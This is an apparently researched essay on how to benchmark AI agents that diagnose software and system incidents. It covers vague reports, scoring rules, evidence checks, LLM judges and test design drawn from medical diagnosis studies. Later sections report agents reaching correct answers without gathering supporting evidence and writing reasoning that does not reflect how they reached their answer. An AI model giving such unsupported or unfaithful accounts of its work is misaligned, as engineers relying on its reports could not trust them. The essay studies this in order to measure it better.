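*ICAE-Bench* (2026) describes several similar tests, including *Ask or Assume*, which also removes context from SWE-bench Verified and studies whether agents notice. *ICAE-Bench* points out that most of this work concerns single functions or patches to existing programs, where a missing detail usually has a local effect. When an agent builds a whole project, as in *ICAE-Bench*, a missing requirement can affect the entire design.

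Asking questions is likely to help less in an incident. The simulated user in a test like *Ambig-SWE* has the missing information because the researchers removed it from the report. A shop's customer could say which pages are slow, when the trouble began and how fast the pages usually load. Those answers might make "customers are complaining about the site" nearly as specific as the checkout report, which would rule out late parcels and confusing layouts. But no customer knows about the disk, so the agent has to find it in the telemetry, where it also needs to recognise that something is missing.

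### A larger search or a wrong frame?

A vague report can lower an agent's score because there are more places to look, or because the agent looks for the wrong kind of problem. Suppose that the chance of a correct diagnosis is the chance of choosing the right frame multiplied by the chance of finding the fault within that frame:

P(correct) = P(right frame) × P(finds the fault, given the right frame)

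Two agents can have the same score but need different help. For example, both might diagnose 40% of incidents after reading "customers are complaining about the site". One always interprets this as slowness, but usually runs out of time before tracing it to the disk (1.0 × 0.4). The other misreads half of the complaints as being about prices or refused cards, but finds the fault in 80% of the cases where it investigates slowness (0.5 × 0.8).

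| Help given | Agent that searches poorly | Agent that frames poorly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| "The problem is slowness" | 40% | 80% |
| Enough time to find the fault in 80% of well-framed cases | 80% | 40% |

These numbers are invented, and real agents will have some of both weaknesses. A framing error may also be temporary, since an agent with more time could discover its mistake and start again. But the example shows why a lower score on vague reports isn't enough to identify what went wrong. Neither ORCA-Bench's two headline scores nor SRE-Marathon's total separates the two weaknesses.

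A larger search would explain Qwen's lower accuracy on distant faults, but a framing error better explains the nine diagnoses of the faulty disk in SREGym. The agents saw the disk's errors and took them for a software problem, so reading more of the application's logs would probably not have helped. Bi and colleagues found that models made many more queries when allowed more reasoning effort, but mostly didn't use the results to change their answers.

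In ORCA-Bench, removing the source code lowered the accuracy of all five models by 9 to 16 percentage points, even though it left agents with much less to read. If the amount of material were the main difficulty, removing some of it should have helped. The code presumably contained evidence that distinguished between causes that looked the same in the telemetry, so the evidence available to an agent may matter more than how much material it has to search.

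Alaboudi and LaToza came closest to separating the two explanations, though they studied developers rather than agents. Hints about the kind of fault helped the developers, but hints about its location didn't. If agents behave the same way, a report that reveals the kind of problem makes a test much easier even if it never names a component. For example, an agent would know to look for slowness even from a vague-sounding report like "The shop's pages are slow today."

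## How can a diagnosis be scored beyond its final answer?

Testers can learn more by grading everything the agent blamed, the propagation path it described, the evidence it looked at and whether it abstained when it should have. If they score only whether the agent named the right cause, a lucky guess gets the same credit as a thorough investigation, and an agent that stopped one step short of the fault scores the same as one that never got near it.

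### Penalising extra causes

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests agents on 59 recorded incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The agent reads the telemetry and a map of the system, then lists the components it considers root causes. If the list leaves out any true root cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed components that are true root causes.

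The storage node is the only root cause in the shop incident, so an agent that named it alone would score 1. Naming the storage node, the database and the advertising service would score 0.33. Naming only the database would score 0, even though the database is on the propagation path.

This rule discourages hedging when an incident has one cause. Suppose an agent gives the storage node a 50% chance of being the cause, the database 30% and advertising 20%. Naming only the storage node scores 0.5 on average. Naming the first two scores half a point 80% of the time, or 0.4 on average, and naming all three always scores 0.33. When an incident may have several causes, listing more of them can help, because missing one reduces the score to zero. An agent that is sure of one cause should add a second if it thinks the second has more than a one-in-three chance of also being a cause. An agent never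 gains by abstaining, since an empty list scores zero and a guess might score more.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%). Averages like these are hard to interpret because an agent could score 50% either by finding every cause in half its runs and naming nothing else, or by always finding the one true cause and always adding a false one.

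Longer investigations did not score higher. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that keep investigating tend to list additional components, such as ones that just showed symptoms at the same time. Some also listed the program that injected the fault, which lowers the score because the benchmark counts the fault itself as the root cause, not the program.

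This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the comparison is between different models. Gemini may have added false causes to correct lists, or it may have missed the true cause more often. Reporting how often each model found every cause, whatever else it listed, would distinguish these possibilities. Short investigations don't guarantee success either. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns in the November results, 12.9 per task, but was not among the top three.

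### Scoring the propagation path

A list of causes doesn't show whether the agent understands how the fault produced the symptom. To grade that, testers need to know the actual path from fault to symptom. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace this path forward from the injected fault instead of backward from the symptom. In the shop, a tester who slowed the disk at 14:05 would check whether the database then slowed down, then payments, and so on up to the storefront.

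According to the dataset's description, *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026), the benchmark's 500 cases come from a train-booking site, a hotel-reservation site and a demonstration shop. Each case includes the data a forward check needs, which are the injection record and telemetry from before and during the fault. Some cases have faults in two services at once.

Fang and colleagues report three averages for 11 models, each based on a different standard of success.

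| What the agent had to do | Cases |
|---|---|
| Name at least one true root-cause service | 76.0% |
| Name one and connect it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |
| Name exactly the true set of root causes | 20.7% |

The first two figures differ by 14.5 percentage points, so in about a fifth of the cases where an agent named a true root cause, it did not give a verified path from that cause to the symptom. Fang and colleagues emphasise this gap, but the drop to 20.7% is much larger. An agent can fail the strictest standard by missing a cause or by adding a false one, and the three percentages don't show which happened more often. An agent that blamed both the storage node and the advertising service would pass the first standard, could pass the second, and would fail the third.

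Lu and colleagues give partial credit for a path. They use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer leaves something out and also when it includes something false. Node F1 applies it to the components on the path, and edge F1 to the links between them, including their direction:

Node F1 = 2 × correct components ÷ (components named + components on the true path)

Edge F1 = 2 × correct links ÷ (links named + links on the true path)

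The true path in the shop has five components and four links. Suppose an agent reports that the database slowed checkout, and that checkout and advertising both slowed the storefront. It names four components, and all but advertising are right, so its node F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.67. It also names three links, but only the one from checkout to the storefront is right. The link from advertising is false, and the link from the database to checkout is wrong because it skips payments. Its edge F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.29. The table compares this agent with two others.

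| Agent's account | Root cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and advertising blamed, as above | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| The true path without payments | Right | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| The true path without the storage node | Wrong | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The last agent has the best path score but missed the fault, so a path score can only supplement a check of the root cause. *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, a related set of 635 cases, reports correctness separately from an F1 score for the causal graph.

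Edge F1 was lower than node F1 for every agent that Lu and colleagues tested. Claude Code with Qwen averaged a node F1 of 0.76 and an edge F1 of 0.57, and the weakest agent, mABC, averaged 0.41 and 0.09. They conclude that working out how a fault travels is harder than spotting which services look abnormal. This is probably true, but part of the gap may arise because omitting one component can remove two links. An agent that leaves out payments misses one of five components but two of four links. Comparing runs by the same agent gives better evidence. In failed runs, node F1 was 16–43% lower than in successful ones, and edge F1 was 43–69% lower.

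The reference paths can also contain mistakes. Lu and colleagues had two reviewers accept or reject each of their 500 draft paths, and the reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the decisions. However, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.59. Each reviewer accepted about 97% of the paths, and two people accepting that many at random would agree about 94% of the time. Seeing the drafts may also have anchored the reviewers.

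### Checking which evidence the agent collected

Lu and colleagues asked each agent to write down its path at the end of the investigation but did not require it to have tested the links. An agent could therefore describe the right path, from the storage node to the storefront, from a map of the shop alone.

*Cloud-OpsBench* checks the agent's tool calls and their results. For each of its 754 cases, annotators listed the facts needed to support the diagnosis, called milestones, along with every query that could reveal each one. Each case has three milestones on average, with about three ways to establish each.

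In one case, a currency service could not find the programs that do its work. Kubernetes finds such programs by their labels. The service was looking for programs labelled "production", but the running ones lacked that label. The milestones were:

- M1: no programs are connected to the service.
- M2: the service requires the "production" label.
- M3: the running programs lack it.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the requirement and the missing label.

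A complete investigation needs M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3, but an agent gets partial credit for an incomplete one. The score is the average of the parts when all of them are required, and the highest score among them when they are alternatives. An agent that establishes only M1 and M2 has half of the M2-and-M3 alternative, so it scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75. It may well name the right cause, but it has not confirmed that the labels differ. Extra queries do not lower this score, and the benchmark measures efficiency separately.

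In another case, an agent gave a correct answer that its evidence didn't fully support. It blamed an artificial delay in the code of a product-catalogue service after seeing the service's slowest responses rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4,000, with no relevant errors in the log. The agent never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. It had received a list of possible fault types that included artificial delays, so it could choose the right answer without seeing the delay.

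GPT-5's correct but incomplete investigations on one application, described earlier, suggested that it stopped too soon. A wrong answer despite complete evidence points to a problem with interpretation. This happened in only 4% of GPT-5's cases on that application, compared with 22% for the smaller model Qwen3-14B. It would therefore make sense to ask GPT-5 to check more, while Qwen3-14B often needs help interpreting the evidence it has already found.

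The harness also affects how much evidence an agent collects. With the same model, GLM-5.1, two harnesses each diagnosed 84% of the shop's incidents correctly, but one gathered complete evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%. On the train-booking site, the Codex harness gathered complete evidence in 81% of cases but was right in only 67%, so it must have misdiagnosed at least 14% of cases after gathering all the required evidence.

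### Separating evidence from reasoning

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests agents on faults in databases and the programs that process their data. It scores the root cause, the evidence and the reasoning separately. Evidence recall is the share of the evidence on an accepted path that the agent inspected. The reasoning score is the share of steps in a reference argument that the agent both performed and justified. An agent that looked at the response times of the shop's disk but never compared them with those from a normal day would have found the evidence without doing the reasoning.

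A correct diagnosis counts as a "lucky guess" if the agent's recall, the share of the accepted evidence it inspected, is below one half. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents blame that table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces them to the revenue figure, so its recall is 1. The other guesses after reading only the dashboard figure and a log, so its recall is one third and its diagnosis counts as a lucky guess.

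Across seven proprietary models, the average model found the root cause in 48% of runs, and 18% of its correct answers lacked enough evidence. Even the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right in 69% of runs, lacked enough evidence for 15% of its correct answers.

All 75 unsupported correct answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. None of the 105 correct answers to tasks like the exchange-rate one, where a number was wrong but nothing had reported an error, was unsupported. In another test, replacing the precise symptom with a generic one reduced both accuracy and unsupported correct answers. A detailed report evidently lets an agent reach the right answer with less investigation.

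"Lucky guess" isn't always a fair description, though. In one set of tasks, someone had renamed a column in a table, and the resulting error message contained the column's name. GPT-5 was right every time, but Kwok and colleagues classed 92% of its runs as lucky guesses. It had found a dependable clue and wasn't relying on luck, just as an agent given the shop's node alert could name the storage node without investigating. The label describes the task as much as the agent, but it is still a warning that the agent might fail without the clue.

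Kwok and colleagues also used the evidence score in training. When they rewarded a model for inspecting the accepted evidence in runs where it reached the right answer, the share of its correct diagnoses that were supported rose from 84% to 95%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. This suggests that the score measures something useful, but the training also rewarded correct answers, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from better investigation.

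### Making it worthwhile to abstain

None of these scores gives an agent a good reason to decline to name a cause. A simple rule can. The agent earns 1 point for a correct diagnosis, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong one, where k is the penalty. If it names a cause that it believes has probability p of being right, it expects to earn

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the agent should name a cause only if it is more than 75% confident. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and with no penalty, any guess is worth making. The shop's engineer, who thought "something else" 36% likely and database overload 32%, should abstain under either penalty.

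The penalty can reverse a ranking. The table gives total scores over 100 incidents for two invented agents.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Abstains when unsure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

The right value of k depends on what happens after the diagnosis. If an engineer will check the answer before acting, a wrong one wastes a few minutes. If the agent restarts payments by itself, a wrong diagnosis could lose orders, so the penalty should be higher. The agent needs to be told the penalty in advance, because otherwise a low score may only mean that it guessed the scoring rules wrong. A tester who doesn't want to choose a penalty can report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*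 similarly counts accuracy and hallucination as separate components for factual questions.

The rule still treats diagnosis as a choice between naming one cause and saying nothing. An engineer would often prefer an answer in between, such as "something beneath the orders database is slow". Suppose that this answer earns half a point if it is right, and that any wrong answer loses 3 points. An agent that is 60% sure of the disk but 95% sure that the trouble lies beneath the database would score −0.6 on average by naming the disk and about 0.33 by giving the broader answer, so it should give the broader one. To set the points for each level of detail, testers would have to judge how useful an answer at that level is.

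### A sound diagnosis by another route

Any list of required evidence may penalise an agent that found the cause another way. An agent could move the shop's database to another machine, see the pages recover and reasonably suspect the old machine's disk without reading the disk's response times. *Cloud-OpsBench* reduces this problem by accepting alternative evidence. Crediting the few valid routes that its annotations missed would raise the share of complete investigations by less than two percentage points. But the benchmark requires the agent to observe the faulty state directly, so an agent that reached the cause by ruling out every other cause gets only partial credit.

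The risk is greater in *DataTrace*, which accepts one evidence path per task. Kwok and colleagues found that in seven of 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from the symptom to the cause could inspect less than half of the accepted evidence, so a good investigation could count as a lucky guess.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If an engineer needs to know which setting to repair, an agent that has never looked at the setting hasn't finished the job, however it reached its answer. But when the aim is to measure diagnostic skill, agents that find good but unusual routes will score too low if the list of required checks leaves those routes out.

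### Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

Grading an agent's written reasoning can mislead because the reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer, and it can look good when the answer is wrong, as it often did in OncoRounds. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids this by grading what the agent observed and ignoring what it wrote about its observations.

But an agent can open a graph without using it. An agent that settled on the disk after reading only the opening report, then looked at the right metrics, would still score full evidence recall. Recall can also reward an agent for opening everything, so Kwok and colleagues also measure evidence precision, the share of inspected items that were on the accepted path. A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If the disk's response times were replaced with normal ones and the agent still blamed the disk,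 the original readings could not have been the reason for its diagnosis. Kwok and colleagues tried this kind of test only in a small pilot, in which they hid evidence from agents.

### When a language model does the grading

A free-text diagnosis has to be judged against the correct one. Comparing the wording is unreliable, and Riddell and colleagues warn that it can hide partly incorrect diagnoses. For example, "a slow disk on the payments machine since 14:05" shares almost every word with the correct answer for the shop but would send an engineer to the wrong machine.

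Many testers use a language model as the judge instead, and its reliability depends on the task. In ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis uses one only to match different names for the same component, which takes little interpretation. Identifying errors in an agent's reasoning takes much more judgment, but the results can still be good. *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* (Riddell and colleagues, University of Waterloo) reports a kappa of 0.92 between human annotators and a GPT-5 judge, although the comparison covered only 30 trajectories. Lu and colleagues had people review 1,000 of the labels that Claude Opus 4.8 gave to agents' queries, and the reviewers accepted 96%. However, the reviewers saw the model's label first, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between labels given independently.

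Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. If a judge passed 10% of wrong diagnoses and failed 5% of right ones, an agent that is right 25% of the time would score 31%, while one that is right 75% of the time would score 74%. Weak agents gain the most because they have more wrong answers that the judge could pass by mistake. The comparison is distorted further if the judge favours models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models from different companies in another of its benchmarks.

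A judge that knows the true cause may also judge the reasoning by the outcome, as the supervisors of trainee doctors did. Telling the judge to ignore the outcome, as Riddell and colleagues did, may not remove this bias. Testers could ask the judge to assess the reasoning before showing it the true cause, but some mistakes would then be harder for it to notice.

People disagree about root causes too. For *CloudIR-Bench*, two annotators marked the summary, root cause and repair in public incident reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89–0.91 for reports from Microsoft Azure and two Google services, but only 0.63–0.64 for those from GitHub and Atlassian. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but a judge that differs from the agreed answer where the annotators first disagreed isn't necessarily wrong.

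*Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, tests repairs by running them instead of using a judge. The agent edits the faulty source code, and a program then tries to reproduce the original failure. Three models that reason before answering each repaired all five incidents, while three that don't repaired one each, mostly because they never finished. A grader reading only final reports could miss that they didn't finish. The test has only five incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare in general. It also doesn't check the agent's explanation, and in SREGym, agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed.

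## How should a test of unspecified diagnosis be designed?

Medical researchers have tested doctors who did not know what was wrong with a patient, what kind of problem to look for, or even that the patient was an actor. Evaluators can adapt these methods to test agents.

### Actors who drop hints

Weiner and colleagues (2010) sent unannounced actors to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee. Moyer's (2010) news report on the study gives a total of 399 visits over two years. In each visit, the actor dropped one medical hint and one about the patient's life. UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care* quotes Weiner's example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control. The standard treatment is to raise the dose, which won't help if the patient has lost their health insurance and can't afford the drug.

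When doctors followed up on a hint, the actors' answers sometimes revealed a real complication and sometimes did not. The table shows how often doctors wrote a treatment plan without errors.

| What lay behind the hints | Error-free plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A complication in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the non-medical ones. They usually had to ask about a hint to make a good plan, but they also had to use the answer. The study had only four scenarios, and every visit contained an opportunity for error, so its error rates are not those of ordinary practice.

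Doctors may also do worse when they don't know they are being examined. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared the internists with 59 fourth-year medical students who saw the same cases in a staged examination. The internists' odds of writing an appropriate plan were less than half the students'. Assuming that internists are at least as competent as students, Schwartz and colleagues conclude that unannounced visits are at least 1.5 to 2.3 times harder than the staged examination. But the students may have had more recent practice at this kind of exam. The internists also had a clinic to run, although a busy clinic is arguably part of what an unannounced visit should test.

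An agent whose instructions say "find the root cause" is in the students' position. It knows that there is something to find.

### Cases that suggest the wrong answer first

Paul Johnson's research group at the University of Minnesota used what it called "garden path" cases, in which early findings point strongly to one disease and later findings count against it. In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues selected four cases of childhood heart disease from hospital records and gave them to four students, four trainees and four experts, who read the findings aloud in a fixed order and said what they were thinking.

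In one case, the child had a narrowing just below the aortic valve. The early findings suggested the common form of the disease, in which the valve itself is narrow. But a narrow valve usually makes a clicking sound, and the next finding was the absence of a click. Eight of the 12 participants still diagnosed the common form. Two of them took the missing click as support for that diagnosis, two never connected the click with the diagnosis, and four recognised the evidence against their diagnosis but kept it.

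Two of those four stopped worrying about the click when an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, because they believed that an enlarged aorta caused the click. In fact, a narrow valve causes both. Their introductory textbook had stated or strongly implied the mistaken explanation.

Six of the eight never mentioned the true disease, although all six could describe it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. A grader who saw only the final diagnoses would have missed all these differences.

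These cases don't show how much harm the early findings did, because nobody diagnosed the same patient without them. *Misleading one detail* (2009) made that comparison with 51 hospital doctors. The doctors misdiagnosed 90% of written cases that contained one misleading detail, and 30% when the researchers left it out. Warning them about misleading information didn't help. Errors fell by nearly half when the doctors had to identify the detail that had led them to their diagnosis and then propose another diagnosis without it.

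The position of a misleading detail can matter too. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2014), 72 trainees in internal medicine diagnosed 12 cases. On complex cases, they were right 43% of the time without a misleading detail, 18% with one near the beginning and 36% with one near the end. The effect depended on how complex the case was, so a test with only easy incidents could miss it.

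### Testing how people change their minds

Script concordance tests isolate one step of diagnosis, judging how a new finding should change an existing hypothesis. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write them. A question about the shop might read: "You are thinking of an overloaded database. You then find that it is handling no more queries than usual. How likely is overload now?" Answers range from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely).

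A panel of experienced people answers the same questions individually, and their choices determine the scores instead of an official right answer. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 members chose −2, two chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers would earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points. Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 panel members, and 15 for important examinations. They say some disagreement within the panel is useful, because questions on which everyone agrees don't distinguish experienced people from beginners as well. They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute the scoring.

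PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a set of 750 such questions that McCoy and colleagues used to test language models in 2025. The models often did worse than senior trainees, which AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. Those models are now old. The format would suit newer ones, but each question supplies a hypothesis, so it can't test whether someone would have thought of that hypothesis.

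### One incident in several versions

Together, these methods suggest a test in which the tester keeps the fault the same and changes one thing about how the agent encounters it. Existing tests contain most parts of this design. The table applies it to the shop's slow disk.

| What varies | Example | Nearest existing test | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report specificity | The four reports, from the node alert to the complaint | ORCA-Bench, which varies how vague its reports are | Every report used for the same fault |
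| Misleading early clue | "Advertising released new software at 14:00" | The random noises of Clark and colleagues | A chosen clue, present in one version and absent in another |
| Diagnosis handed over | "Payments is broken, please fix it" | The wrong-device and wrong-cause tickets of Tseng and colleagues | A correct diagnosis in some versions |
| Late decisive evidence | The disk's response times are missing for the first 20 minutes | The medical sequences of Feng and colleagues | Telemetry that the agent has to request |
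| No fault | The same reports about a healthy shop | The healthy networks of Tseng and colleagues | Every report used with and without a fault |

Recordings make it practical to change the report and leave everything else alone. *Cloud-OpsBench* breaks a live system, confirms that the fault took effect, and saves what the agent's tools could have observed, so different agents can investigate an identical incident. But an agent can't restart a service in a recording and see what happens, so testing repairs would still require a live system.

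The closest existing test comes from Tseng and colleagues, who wrote six versions of the ticket for each of 72 healthy networks. A standard technical ticket led to false diagnoses in 17% of the runs that produced an answer, compared with 47% for the ticket without checkable details. The reporter's tone mattered much less. Of two tickets with the same details, the hesitant one led to false diagnoses in 31% of runs and the demanding one in 28%.

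The size of the increase varied widely between agents. Claude Code's rate of false diagnoses rose from 11% to 74%, while that of SADE, an agent with written procedures for different kinds of fault, rose only from 24% to 34%. Claude Code also ran out of turns in about half of its runs on the vaguest tickets. Tseng and colleagues didn't rewrite the tickets about real faults, so their results can't show whether the same wording also makes agents miss faults.

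In the medical experiments, the researcher decided what the doctors read first. An agent chooses its own queries, so the tester has to put a misleading clue in the opening report to make sure the agent sees it early. The clue should be true but irrelevant, such as a harmless software release, because a false statement would test whether the agent trusts its sources.

If every diagnosis given to an agent were wrong, the agent could do well by ignoring them all. The test shouldn't reward that habit, because Seegers and colleagues found that a reporter's theory is sometimes useful. Including versions with a correct diagnosis would show whether the agent checks the diagnoses it is given or just distrusts them.

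*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100 replayed incidents, half with enough evidence for a diagnosis and half with one necessary kind of data removed. If an agent stopped or called for help in 42 of the incomplete incidents and six of the complete ones, its rate of appropriate stopping would be 84% and its rate of unnecessary stopping would be 12%. Both figures are needed, since an agent that always called for help would score 100% on the first. The proposed test would also supply the missing data later, to see whether an agent that has already named a cause revises its diagnosis.

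Healthy systems should make up a substantial part of the test. In *Causely* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own diagnostic product, two of four agents without the product reported a fault on a healthy system 67% of the time, and the other two never did. Measuring a false-alarm rate reliably takes many runs. An agent with no false alarms in three runs could still have a true rate as high as 63%. If it had none in 50 runs on different healthy systems, the upper limit would be about 6%.

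The test should use each report both with and without a fault, so that an agent can't tell from the wording whether it faces a control task. This follows Weiner and colleagues, whose actors dropped hints whether or not the hints pointed to a real problem. The instructions should also be neutral, for example "Respond to this message" rather than "Find the root cause".

The test also needs to use the same report for several kinds of incident. "Customers are complaining about the site" could refer to a slow disk, wrong prices, refused cards or late parcels. An agent that always looks for slowness would do well on the slow disk and fail on the others, revealing a weakness in problem framing that a test with only slow-disk incidents would miss. None of the tests described so far does this systematically.

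### What to record

An agent that wrongly blames "payments" when the disk is at fault may never have considered the disk, or may have considered and rejected it. To distinguish these cases, *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counted a service as considered if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or queries. When the model Qwen3.7-Plus could only look up raw metrics, it never considered the faulty service in 30% of runs on a train-booking system with 64 services, compared with at most 2.4% of runs on two smaller systems. It was wrong in 72% of the train-booking runs, so it must have considered the faulty service but not chosen it in about 42% of runs on that system.

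An agent can mention a service in a long list without seriously considering it. Feltovich and colleagues separately recorded when a participant mentioned a disease and when the participant weighed a finding for or against it. For an agent, the equivalent of weighing a finding would be the first query whose result could confirm or rule out the true cause.

The record should also show how the agent responds to contrary evidence. Luo and colleagues gave agents a tool that ranked the likely causes, and its first suggestion was right more than 80% of the time. When the agent could also use tools that flagged unusual metrics, it abandoned a correct suggestion in 9.3% of runs and replaced a wrong one with the right answer in only 3.8%. With tools for reading raw metrics instead, these figures were 5.8% and 5.3%. Because changing a diagnosis can make it worse, a test should count both how often the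 agent abandons a correct diagnosis and how often it corrects a wrong one.

A tester could examine these changes more closely with script concordance questions. After a query returns an important result, the harness could copy the run and ask the copy how much the result supports each hypothesis, while the original continues undisturbed. This proposed method avoids a problem with testing doctors, who may start to reconsider a diagnosis just because somebody asks about it.

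It is better to ask an agent how it interprets the findings while it is working than after it has reached a diagnosis. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* describes physicians who interpreted the same findings differently depending on their final diagnosis. Those who decided on a pulled muscle played down findings that others took as signs of a heart problem. Most were fairly or very certain, although the case was ambiguous.

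The copy could also assign probabilities, totalling 100%, to its suspected causes, "something else" and "no fault". Over many incidents, causes that an agent gives an 80% probability should be correct about 80% of the time. Recording these probabilities at several points in an investigation would show whether the agent's confidence rises because of new evidence or merely because the investigation has lasted longer.

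It is harder to judge from the record whether an agent stopped too soon. Riddell and colleagues told their graders to mark premature commitment if a model listed fewer than two reasonable alternatives before settling on a cause. One of Feltovich and colleagues' most experienced experts would have failed that test in a straightforward case, where he considered only the correct disease. In the valve case, he also began with a single hypothesis, saying that it held "until proved otherwise", but he considered the other forms as soon as he learned that there was no click. He got both cases right. It is better to check what evidence the agent had when it stopped, and whether any of it contradicted the answer.

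Finally, the test should record the location and the kind of fault separately, because an engineer who is given the right service but the wrong kind of fault would repair the wrong thing. When Qwen3.7-Plus wrote its own analysis code, it named the right service in 85% of Luo and colleagues' cases, but in 46% of all runs it named the right service and got the kind of fault wrong. It identified none of the disk faults and called most of them processor faults.

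### How many incidents are enough?

Suppose an agent diagnoses 35% of incidents from the checkout report and 25% from the complaint. If the tester uses different incidents for the two reports, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 325

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle part measures how much results vary by chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many incidents.

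Using the same incidents for both reports usually reduces the number. An incident that the agent gets right both times, or wrong both times, says nothing about which report is harder. What matters is d, the share of incidents in which the outcome changes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.10²) ÷ 0.10²

| Right only with the checkout report | Right only with the complaint | d | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
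| 26.25% | 16.25% | 42.5% | 325 |
| 15% | 5% | 20% | 149 |
| 12% | 2% | 14% | 102 |

In the top row, success with one report is independent of success with the other. Even then, the tester needs only 325 incidents, each used twice, instead of 650. Because d is unknown in advance, the tester should first estimate it with a small pilot.

Running the same incident several times adds less information than running the same number of different incidents. If an incident's results correlate at 0.7 from run to run, three runs of each of 100 incidents carry about as much information as single runs of 125 different ones (300 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7)). Near-copies of an incident cause the same problem. The 375 RCAEval cases that Luo and colleagues used cover only 75 combinations of system, faulty service and fault type (three systems, each with five faulty services and five kinds of fault).

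Testing more conditions also requires more incidents. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 26%. Dividing the 5% significance level by six would prevent this but raise the number of incidents needed from 149 to about 230. With seven versions of each, that makes 1,610 runs per agent. At about 28 cents and six minutes a run, based on the figures Tseng and colleagues report, those runs would cost roughly $440 and take a week. Runs on larger systems would cost more, and writing and checking 230 distinct incidents would probably cost more than the runs themselves.

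Large effects require far fewer incidents. Detecting a fall from 43% to 18%, like the one that early misleading details caused among Mamede and colleagues' trainees, would take only about 50 incidents per condition, even without pairing. A team with a small budget could test misleading clues first and leave the finer differences between reports for later.

### Who decides what the cause was?

All these calculations assume that the tester knows the right answer. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* disputes this for three incidents in OpenRCA's bank data:

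- Bank 0: The answer is high memory use on a database server at 14:57, but its memory was about 98% full before, during and after that time.
- Bank 60: The answer is a server's high disk use, but 13 components look abnormal, and many of them look worse than that server.
- Bank 47: The answer is an overloaded processor on one of two servers, but the two behave almost identically, and the supposedly faulty one responded faster during the incident.

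Traversal sells a competing approach, but anyone with the data can check these claims. If they are correct, "the data do not show the cause" would be the best answer to at least the first two incidents, and OpenRCA would mark it wrong. Three incidents out of 335 are too few to show how common the problem is.

Gopal and Krishnan looked for such cases more systematically. They gave a language model the official answer and had it search for a chain of evidence leading to that answer. If it found none, they attributed the failure to ambiguous data rather than poor reasoning. As they acknowledge, this undercounts ambiguous cases, because someone who knows the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would never have suggested. Reviewers of doctors' errors also have the benefit of hindsight.

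A fairer design would give the evidence to several engineers who work separately and aren't told the answer. Jiang and colleagues keep only incidents that can be diagnosed from the evidence supplied, which makes the answers more reliable but removes the ambiguous incidents that a test of unspecified diagnosis most needs. The proposed test would keep those incidents and accept "the evidence leaves these two possible causes" as the right answer.

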